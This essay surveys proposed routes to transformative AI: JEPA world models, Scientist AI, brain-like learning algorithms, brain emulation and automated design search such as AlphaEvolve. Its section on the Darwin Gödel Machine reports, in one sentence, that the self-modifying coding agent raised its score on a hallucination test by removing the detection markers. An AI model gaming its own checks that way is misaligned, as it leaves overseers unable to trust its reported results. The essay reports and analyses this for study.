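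LeCun's example for the second premise is a 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours, while developers with billions of hours of recorded driving still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. The 20 hours exclude the years before the first lesson, which LeCun argues built the world model that makes the lessons so short. At 16 waking hours a day, those years add up to about 100,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 watched at least ten times as much video, but its ability to anticipate what people will do still gets worse when it has to predict more than a second ahead. Evolution may also give babies an advantage. Transformer notes that newborns only minutes old prefer patterns arranged like a face.

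The robot experiment fits LeCun's picture of learning as long observation followed by brief practice. So do language models, which can often pick up a new task from a few examples after training on trillions of tokens. The picture is therefore a good argument for pretraining on broad data, but a weaker one for JEPA in particular.

### Whether abstract prediction is the key

The best evidence for the third premise is that JEPA models perform well with few parameters. In a test on kitchen videos, V-JEPA 2 predicted what a person would do one second later. Averaged over the different actions, the right answer was among its top five guesses 39.7 per cent of the time. The previous best system, which used a language model and had about eight times as many parameters, scored 27.6 per cent.

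LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. Agenda Digitale reports that it succeeded 86 to 96 per cent of the time on simulated tasks such as pushing a block, and planned in about one second, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier model, DINO-WM. DINO-WM also predicts in an abstract space, so the speed-up shows the value of LeWorldModel's more compact summary, with 192 numbers per image, but does not compare abstract prediction with predicting pixels. LeWorldModel plans only about five steps ahead, and its developers have tested it only in simulation.

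*JEPA Dots* (2026) added instructions in everyday language, such as a request to move a named object, to a model of 39 million parameters. The model completed 84.9 per cent of a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with about 70 per cent for systems built on a newer version of V-JEPA 2. On the hardest group of tasks it scored 64.8 per cent, barely above the 63.0 per cent of a small model that combines vision and language, which was tested under a different procedure.

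In the theoretical paper *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (May 2026), David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that LeJEPA's embeddings recover the hidden causes of what a camera sees, such as position and speed, up to a rotation, if those quantities follow a bell-shaped distribution and change in a sufficiently simple way. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes their test on a simulated arm with two joints. When the training data covered all the joint angles evenly, the model recovered the angles with an R² of about 0.95 (1 is perfect). When the data came from an agent pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. A companion paper found that current world models are brittle.

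The same problem appeared in the Othello and New York experiments, where models learned better maps from random moves than from purposeful ones. This makes internet video harder to rely on, because people usually film themselves doing something on purpose. An agent that explores for itself could fill the gaps in this data, but it would need some of the slow real-world experience that a world model is supposed to reduce the need for.

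Dreamer is also evidence that JEPA is not the only way forward. It learns by reconstructing images, which LeCun considers a mistake, and still produces representations good enough for planning. Skipping this reconstruction seems to save a great deal of computing, but nobody has shown that skipping it is necessary.

### A text model against one 660 times larger

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 29 October 2026) compared a JEPA for text with much larger language models. The experiment measured something narrower than which model understands the world better, though press coverage presented it as a test of that. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026), for example, describes the study as claiming that a small, well-fed model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

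Balestriero and LeCun took 1,024 captioned images. For each one, they found the ten most similar images according to DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and the ten most similar captions according to the text model being tested. The score is the average share of image-caption pairs that appear in both lists of ten, and random lists would score about 0.01. Their JEPA, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion, scored 0.154.

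They attribute the result to what each model learns to treat as related. They trained the JEPA to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of the same picture, which have little in common except the picture. A language model learns to connect the beginning of a text with its continuation, which also share an author and a style, so it spends some of its capacity on wording. The controlled comparison supports this explanation. A next-token model of the same size, trained on the same texts, scored only 0.111, and the JEPA reached about that score with 42 times fewer samples.

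So the training objective strongly affects this measure. But a model can agree with a vision model about which scenes are alike without being able to predict what will happen in them. The study involved no robots and no physics, and its theory does not cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, which are the kind LeCun wants to build. The JEPA also benefited indirectly from images, because a captioning model with access to the pictures wrote two of the three descriptions of each one. In a smaller test, replacing those descriptions with paraphrases written from text alone reduced the score from 0.107 to 0.060. Even so, the best model in the study learned only from text, which casts some doubt on LeCun's premise that text leaves out the physical world.

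Balestriero and LeCun also proved that, under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained separately on images and text learn the same representation up to a rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, replied that the conditions contradict each other in the most natural case, where both views show exactly the same scene. For example, if a world has three equally common scenes and the embedding is a single number, one encoder could give the scenes the values −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and another could give them 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. Both encoders are perfect solutions, because their values have the required average of 0 and variance of 1, and each always gives two views of a scene the same value. But no rotation turns one into the other, since a rotation in one dimension can only flip the sign. Li accepts that the experiments are still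 evidence about which kinds of training pairs work better, but the theorem does not explain them. Balestriero and LeCun also state that no experiment meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

### Robots built on language models

One test of whether language models can deal with the physical world is how well systems built on them control robots. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which extends its Gemini models to control robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. That is higher than any of V-JEPA 2-AC's scores for handling objects, but a production line repeats the same few tasks, while V-JEPA 2-AC worked in laboratories it had no data from.

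General-purpose models can control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That success rate would be far too low for a home or a factory, but it is remarkable for a model that was not designed to control robots, and it makes LeCun's conclusion look too strong.

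Visual perception remains a weakness of AI models. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One example in Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* is to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

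Two other benchmarks had similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53 per cent of 8,573 failed answers from 24 models to errors in perception, 41 per cent to missing what the picture only implied, and 5 per cent to faulty reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions, found that models were consistently weak on visual tasks that people find easy.

This pattern is roughly what LeCun would predict. If intelligence grows from perception, models that can prove famous theorems should not misread a neon sign. But Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the test probably exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. Google also reports significant progress on the test in six months. The gap looks more like a problem that better visual training can fix than a permanent limit.

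AI could also be transformative without reaching human-level intelligence. LeCun defines intelligence by how quickly a system learns unfamiliar tasks, and a model could be slow to learn new kitchen tasks while still automating mathematics, software development and much of theoretical science. Weak physical understanding would matter more for research that depends on laboratory work. Even there, people or specialised robots could do the physical work, though the research would be slower.

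### Scientist AI

A world model has no goals. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the photograph sets the goal, and the planner chooses actions to reach it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to use this separation of prediction from goals to make powerful AI safer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. One part generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability, and the other answers questions by averaging over the theories.

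Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.6 and implies a 1 per cent chance that a new drug will damage the liver, while another has a probability of 0.4 and implies a 50 per cent chance. Weighting each theory by its probability gives an overall risk of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 50, or about 21 per cent. A system that used only the more probable theory would put the risk at 1 per cent.

A good enough predictor of this kind could be transformative without acting. It could suggest hypotheses and identify the experiment that would best distinguish between them, which people would then carry out. The main obstacle is speed, because people would have to read every answer and decide what to do next, and this would slow the rapid research that Cotra's scenario requires. A developer could remove the delay by writing a program that queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then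 performs it, much as the robot's planner does. That would turn the predictor into an agent and give up the design's main safety advantage. It is also uncertain how much computing the predictor would need. Bengio and his colleagues proposed a research plan rather than a working system, and weighing every plausible theory could take far more computing than making a single good prediction.

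## Copying how the brain learns

People can learn a profession from a few years of experience, with a brain that uses very little power. No AI system comes close to this combination, so the brain is an obvious thing to copy.

Researchers could work out the brain's learning algorithm and write a program that uses it. The program would start with no more knowledge than a newborn and learn the rest. Alternatively, they could copy one particular brain cell by cell, including its skills and memories, which is called whole brain emulation. Emulation requires much less understanding of how the brain works, but it requires a vast amount of data from scanning one brain, which the learning program doesn't need.

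### Byrnes's case for a brain-like learner

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a program using the brain's learning algorithm would be far more powerful than a language model and need far less computing power. He counts an AI as human-level only if it could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

He points out that a single brain design, hardly changed since people lived on the African savannah, produced farming, science and rockets, though it didn't evolve to produce any of them. People can also learn to control an unfamiliar robot remotely without a redesigned brain. He concludes that an algorithm that can learn almost anything people do must exist, and that a computer could presumably run it.

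He then argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple, because its design has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so genes cannot list them all and must supply a much shorter recipe for a brain that learns. This is a good argument against the idea that researchers would have to program an adult's knowledge by hand. But 750 megabytes would still be an enormous computer program, and even a short recipe can take a long time to find. A commenter under the essay points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing it took years of research.

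Byrnes also thinks most of the recipe describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it begins with random connections and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning in much the same way. If so, researchers need to discover one learning method instead of hundreds. He admits that nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations based on them have no practical use.

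His remaining premise is that language models lack this algorithm and will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He says he won't argue for this in the essay. His readers are most likely to reject this premise, since he estimates that more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety and governance expect language models to reach superintelligence.

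### Training on a gaming computer

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics processor could train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. He doesn't defend this guess in the essay either, but refers readers to his earlier *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). There he gives a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090 processor could run such an AI at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years making it efficient.

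The estimate comes from counting signals in the brain. Each synapse passes on at most about one signal per second on average, and Byrnes allows one arithmetic operation for each signal:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 signal per second × 1 operation = 10¹⁴ operations per second.

The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on the brain's computing power Byrnes used, allowed for up to ten times as many signals and 100 operations per signal. That would require about 1,200 of these processors. Byrnes thinks even his own figure is too high, because imitating individual cells is wasteful. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He would reduce his figure by a factor of perhaps 100, but says he is giving no justification for that number.

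Twenty years of brain activity at 10¹⁴ operations per second comes to about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 300 times fewer than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. One RTX 4090 would still take 24 years to perform them. The training time falls to about three months only with the unexplained factor of 100. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten data-centre processors instead and finish in a couple of weeks.

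Memory could be another obstacle. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. He raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A hundred gigabytes would not fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept his original odds. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* adds that the RTX 4090 reaches its top speed only when multiplying dense grids of numbers, whereas brain activity is sparse.

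Byrnes's estimate is therefore possible but poorly supported. If it is too low by a factor of a thousand, large companies could still afford to build such a system, but his prediction that tens of thousands of groups around the world could do so would be wrong.

### From first success to superintelligence

Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast about language models.

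He defends this estimate at more length than the one about training. A language model acquires human knowledge early by imitating text, then has difficulty going beyond it. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so most of the difficulty would come before the system did anything impressive. After that, developers could add more neurons, run the system faster, and make copies that share what they learn.

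The commenter replies that people would build worse versions first. An early brain-like system might need a thousand times as much computing as a brain, and companies would run it on their largest clusters, probably combined with a language model. It would be useful long before anyone could train one on a gaming computer. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best player's.

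Byrnes replies that slow progress requires a lasting bottleneck, and he cannot see what it would be. He thinks that once researchers understood the brain in outline, 100,000 neuroscience papers would help them fill in the details. But the commenter has named a plausible bottleneck, the work of making an inefficient algorithm efficient. Language models needed years of that work, and Byrnes gives no strong reason why a brain-like system would need almost none.

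### Whether someone would have found it already

Byrnes argues that a much better algorithm could remain undiscovered even though companies have spent billions of dollars on AI. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, but points out that people can overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame. He doubts that billions of dollars would necessarily have produced a proof, and thinks the proof might still turn out to be elegant.

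Alpöge and Claude proved it 17 months later. Claude had failed at the problem as recently as August 2026, although Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a related result. The history still supports Byrnes's narrow point, since many talented people had failed to prove it for more than 160 years despite a great reward. But the example is now a much weaker reply to this objection, because billions of dollars spent on general-purpose AI did lead to a solution.

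The proof provides little evidence about whether a more efficient learning algorithm exists. Claude had learned from far more text than any mathematician could read, so its success isn't evidence that it learns as efficiently as a person. The proof's length also doesn't show whether the idea behind it is simple, because computer-checkable proofs are much longer than those people write for one another.

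### Whether language models will get there first

If language models reach superintelligence soon, a better algorithm may not matter. In a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes explained why he doubts they will. He said that language models get most of their ability from imitation and comparatively little from reinforcement learning.

He also returned to his argument that imitation cannot reproduce a long course of learning. He doubted that millions of language models, left for thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world to explore, would keep building new knowledge as people have. In an example that would be easier to test, he guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

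Byrnes withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau", because they can keep improving in some respects and still never match the brain in others. He also admitted that their progress would probably have surprised him if someone had forced him to guess beforehand.

The Riemann proof is compatible with what he said in the interview, but it weakens one of his explanations. He had said that language models succeed at olympiad problems because their training data contains tens of thousands of similar problems, which all draw on a limited set of techniques. That can hardly explain a proof that no one had been able to find. However, he had allowed that a language model might come up with a major new mathematical concept. He doubted only that it could keep developing the concept for months without changing its parameters, and one proof does not show that it can.

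Language models might also discover the brain-like algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only as other research tools do, such as Google or PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. That view has become hard to maintain since Claude found the central algorithm against the Exponential Time Hypothesis by itself. Byrnes also replies that he hardly cares who finds the brain-like algorithm, because he is most worried about what happens afterwards.

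### Benefits and dangers

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work at Google DeepMind, is less sure that the brain is a general learner. He told Transformer that people may only be better at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world". Instincts about faces and social situations may be useless to an AI that predicts how proteins fold. But people have also mastered quantum physics, which evolution is very unlikely to have prepared them for.

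Marblestone sees a danger in moving away from language models. A model trained on a huge sample of human writing picks up roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust, but a system that learns entirely from its own experience has no such starting point. He thinks developers may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first.

Byrnes agrees about the danger, and hopes that attempts to reverse-engineer the cortex keep failing until somebody knows how to make the result safe. He expects an AI that chooses actions by their consequences to become ruthless by default. Since most people are not ruthless, he studies how the brain's own rewards produce kindness and other social instincts. Out of caution, he declines to describe in detail how he thinks the algorithm works, which makes his argument harder to evaluate.

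### Emulating a brain cell by cell

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, from a simulation, which only produces similar behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent something if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the writer would contain the memory of that event, if the writer still had it.

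To emulate a brain, researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and scan each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every cell from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. This gives a wiring diagram, or connectome. Researchers must then infer how each cell behaves, including how easily it fires and how strongly each synapse affects the next cell. The wiring alone doesn't determine this, so they also need recordings from living brains. Finally, a computer calculates the activity of all the cells over time, ideally while they receive input from a simulated body and control its movements.

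Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The table combines their figures with newer ones for the fly.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 300 | All | About half |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons | About 1 million |
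| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre with about 16,000 cells, mostly uncorrected | A few very small areas |

The worm *C. elegans* shows the risk of relying on wiring alone. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, and recent models reproduce its zigzag crawl but not its full behaviour. Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

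### What the simulated flies can do

The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, is remarkably simple. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how it works. Each neuron has a voltage that drifts back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. When neuron j fires, it changes the voltage of neuron i in proportion to

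c × Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits other cells. All the neurons have the same threshold and other properties, and the researchers chose the single constant c by trial and error.

Even so, when they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, a separate model of the fly's visual system accurately predicts which neurons respond to different images. Wiring may be a better guide in flies than in people, because fly brains are very similar to one another and, as Mineault notes, learning shapes the mammalian cortex far more.

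In March 2026 Eon Systems connected Shiu's fly brain model, with about 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated fly body. The simulated fly stretched its legs, rubbed its front feet together and drank from a bowl, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon did not release the code linking the brain to the body, which was the new part of the work. Without that code, outsiders cannot tell how much of the behaviour came from the brain model.

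In September, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a larger map, the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Leong (2026) reports in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that it has over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. The map includes the nerve cord that carries signals to and from the body, which makes it more useful for controlling a virtual fly. Within days, programmers had connected it to video games including Doom and Super Mario 64, where Mario repeatedly ran into walls.

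Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not show a fly brain turning what it senses into action. The programmer of one that played a rhythm game said it had overlearned a single song and made little use of what was on the screen. Others had a flexible network trained on top of the connectome, and that network could have produced most of the behavior. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues trained a network to convert activity from a model of the worm's brain into movements of a fly's body, and the fly walked convincingly. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. Better evidence would be a correct prediction of what happens when researchers silence a particular neuron.

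### Cost and time for a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030 and gives a budget of $100 billion for a human connectome. These figures are optimistic, since mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of small animals. Scans of one human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 trillion gigabytes.

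Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a mouse connectome have fallen quickly. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that the work would take up to 17 years and that human corrections alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, Asimov Press, 2026) suggests about $100 million and five years. The savings would come from swelling the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, labelling neurons with distinct colours, and having AI correct most of the tracing errors. Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain. Eon's plan to emulate one within two years looks much too ambitious.

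Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate, but the two are not independent, because one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 report. A connectome would be only part of the work. Researchers cannot record every neuron in a living human brain, so they would have to infer each cell's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which they cannot yet do reliably even in small animals. To work as a scientist, the emulation would also have to learn, which requires realistic rules for how its synapses change.

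Running the emulation would take far more computing than Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to need. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating even a mouse brain, with simplified neurons, would take one to two terabytes of memory and about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is Byrnes's upper limit for a human-level AI. Emulation needs more computing because it has to reproduce every cell when nobody knows which details matter.

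An emulated scientist could be transformative if developers could run many fast copies. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely to ever compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. Given how far AI has come by other routes, emulation will probably arrive too late to be the first route to transformative AI. Research towards it could matter sooner, because a detailed map of a brain might help somebody work out the brain's learning algorithm long before anyone can emulate a person. That would bring developers closer to building the kind of AI that Byrnes and Marblestone consider dangerous, which would lack the human values of an emulated person.

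## Automated search for better AI designs

The brain's learning algorithm arose through variation and natural selection, and developers could look for an AI algorithm in a similar way. An automated process would propose designs, test them, keep the best and use those as starting points for new ones. A design might be the layout of a neural network, the rule that adjusts its parameters, or the code for a whole training run. People would write the search program and decide what counts as better, but they would not have to invent the final method.

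Evolution shows that such a search can produce human intelligence if it runs for long enough. The case for this route therefore depends mostly on whether developers can run the search with vastly less computation and find tests that select for general ability.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn as many parts of an AI system as possible. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) contrasted this with the manual approach of most researchers, who discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assume that somebody will later combine them. His list of possible building blocks had nearly 60 entries, from attention mechanisms to planning algorithms, and he called it very partial. Earlier attempts had combined about 6 to 13 such blocks, and combining dozens or hundreds might take an effort like the Apollo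 programme.

In Clune's alternative, one search is for network architectures and another is for learning algorithms. The second usually relies on meta-learning, in which an inner loop trains a network on a task and an outer loop changes how the network learns, so that it does better on new tasks. Evolution similarly shaped brains that learn within a lifetime. Clune and his colleagues used meta-learning to tackle catastrophic forgetting in a network that learned 600 tasks in a row.

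The algorithm would also have to generate its own training environments, which Clune considered the hardest part. Self-play gives an agent increasingly strong opponents but leaves the environment fixed, so an agent that plays only Go will never learn to drive or write poetry, however long it trains. POET, a system Clune helped build, was a step toward generating environments. It created new obstacle courses for simulated walkers as the walkers improved.

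Clune's main evidence, apart from evolution, was the history of machine learning. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. They then designed features such as edge detectors and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they trained whole vision systems from data, which worked better. By 2019 automated search had also found network architectures that beat human designs on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which many researchers competed. Clune expected learning and search to replace hand design in the rest of machine learning too. He thought AI-generating algorithms would probably reach general AI before the manual approach did, though he was very unsure.

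Events since then have supported only part of this. Language models learn nearly all their knowledge from data, but people designed their architecture and training methods. This manual approach was more promising than it looked in 2019, because it needed far fewer separate building blocks than Clune's list implied.

### Whether the search has to be open-ended

Clune argues that a search for intelligence should collect designs that are new and interesting, because nobody can tell in advance which of them will prove useful. He argues that keeping only the designs with the highest scores on an intelligence test would fail, because nearly all early designs would score zero and the search would have nothing to select. He borrows an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagined trying to breed human-level intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria. A score can also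 be deceptive, meaning that it rewards changes that lead to a dead end. Microwave ovens, for example, came from radar technology, which nobody would have found by paying engineers to heat food a little faster each year.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a search as open-ended if an observer finds its outputs both novel and learnable. Suppose the observer has seen the first t outputs and tries to predict a later one, number T. The outputs are novel if, for any fixed t, the expected error keeps reaching new highs as T increases. They are learnable if, for any fixed T, the expected error falls as t increases. Television static is not learnable because watching more of it doesn't improve the predictions, while the ticking of a clock is too regular to be novel. Mathematics is both novel and learnable, since future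 theorems are hard to predict but easier for someone who has studied the existing ones.

Hughes and colleagues claim that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and that developers already have what they need to build such a system on top of large pretrained models. The first claim plausibly describes what a superhuman scientist would produce, but it doesn't imply that developers need an open-ended search to build one.

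Clune's objection to direct tests is also much weaker for a search that starts with a language model. A model that can already solve some research problems gets an informative score on a test of them, whereas bacteria would not. Test scores can still mislead the search. Javed expects that the continually learning agents he and Sutton want to build will at first perform worse than existing systems, so a search that kept only the top scorers would discard them.

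### What it would cost to rerun evolution

In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to repeat evolution from the first animals with neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a time and that their nervous systems were, on average, about as simple as a tiny worm's, performing the equivalent of 10⁴ operations per second. Evolution took roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, or several hundred million years, so the total is

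10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations.

This is about 5 × 10¹⁵ times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about three trillion years.

The true figure could be higher because the estimate covers only nervous systems. A simulation would also need bodies and an environment, and an environment detailed enough to reward intelligence might take more computation to simulate than the brains. Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, so our existence is little evidence of how often evolution fails. If only one planet in a million with animals ever produces a species like ours, a developer should expect to need a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ operations.

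There are also good reasons to expect a lower figure. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, and for most species a bigger brain was not worth the food it required. A developer could select directly for learning ability, discard failures early and start from a network that already learns. Gradient descent is also far more efficient than random mutation. But even a search ten trillion times more efficient than evolution would need 10²⁸ operations, about 500 times as many as GPT-4's training used. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only a small weight in her forecast.

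Byrnes, who thinks researchers will have to discover the brain's algorithm themselves, doubts that developers can run a broad search over learning algorithms, because each candidate has to learn for a long time before anyone can tell how good it is. For this reason, he says, developers mostly use such searches to adjust a handful of settings, and even the ambitious searches in the literature explore a space of only about 100 bits. That amounts to 10³⁰ possibilities, but 100 bits is only enough to specify about a dozen characters of code, and a working learning algorithm takes thousands.

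In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a neural network, the meta-network, as the learning rule for other neural networks, called agents. The meta-network receives a record of what an agent did, what it predicted and what rewards followed, and outputs targets towards which the agent's policy and predictions should move. Some of these predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the meta-network can use them in whatever way turns out to help. Many agents learn this way in different games, and gradient descent adjusts the meta-network to increase the rewards they go on to earn, instead of trying out rules one by one.

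The rule discovered by training on 57 Atari games outperformed the existing human-designed rules on those games, including the one used in MuZero. It also outperformed them on a set of games not used to discover it. A network with many adjustable parameters can represent far more rules than 100 bits can, so Byrnes's figure no longer describes the most ambitious searches. But people still chose the agents' architecture, the information the rule receives and the form of its output. The search supplied one important part of an otherwise human design, and it did so in games, where each attempt takes few resources and the score is exact.

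### How AlphaEvolve works

Random mutation is especially wasteful when the design is a computer program, because changing a character at random usually breaks it. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that at least make sense. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines such a model with evolutionary search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a loop in which a language model generates programs and an evaluator scores them.

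A person first describes the problem, supplies a simple program that solves it badly, and writes the evaluator. AlphaEvolve then takes some of the better programs from its database and has the language model modify them. It runs each new program and scores the result. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go into the database, and the loop repeats.

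To avoid the dead ends that worried Clune, AlphaEvolve keeps more than just the top-scoring programs. It can divide the programs into separate populations, called islands, that evolve mostly on their own. It can also keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. This gives an unusual program time to improve before it has to compete with the top-scoring one.

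In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. It has also improved the training of the models it runs on. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by about 1 per cent. These figures imply that the code took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so reducing its running time to zero would have saved little more than 5 per cent. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1 per cent.

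The method does not depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

Automated search depends on a good evaluator, and writing one can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions. They often could not state what they wanted until they saw a program satisfy the evaluator in a way they had not intended.

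The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and others introduced in 2025, applies a similar search to a coding agent's own code. The agent rewrites parts of itself, such as its tools for editing files, and the system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of the working ones. The agent's score on a standard software-engineering test rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the improvement came from how the agent used it. In one run, the agent raised its score on a test for made-up tool results by removing the markers used to detect them.

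### How far models can do AI research

Finding a new way to train models is harder than speeding up existing code. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public record of both kinds of work. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted four recent improvements credited to AI agents by April 2026. It cautions that the ideas may already have been in the agents' training data.

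People have made the deepest contributions to the speedrun. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a new method for updating a network's parameters, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. Developers have since used Muon in frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2. By contrast, an AI system that beat the best human versions of one piece of chip code by more than 15 per cent used a strategy similar to the best human ones but carried it out better, according to the experts who had set the task.

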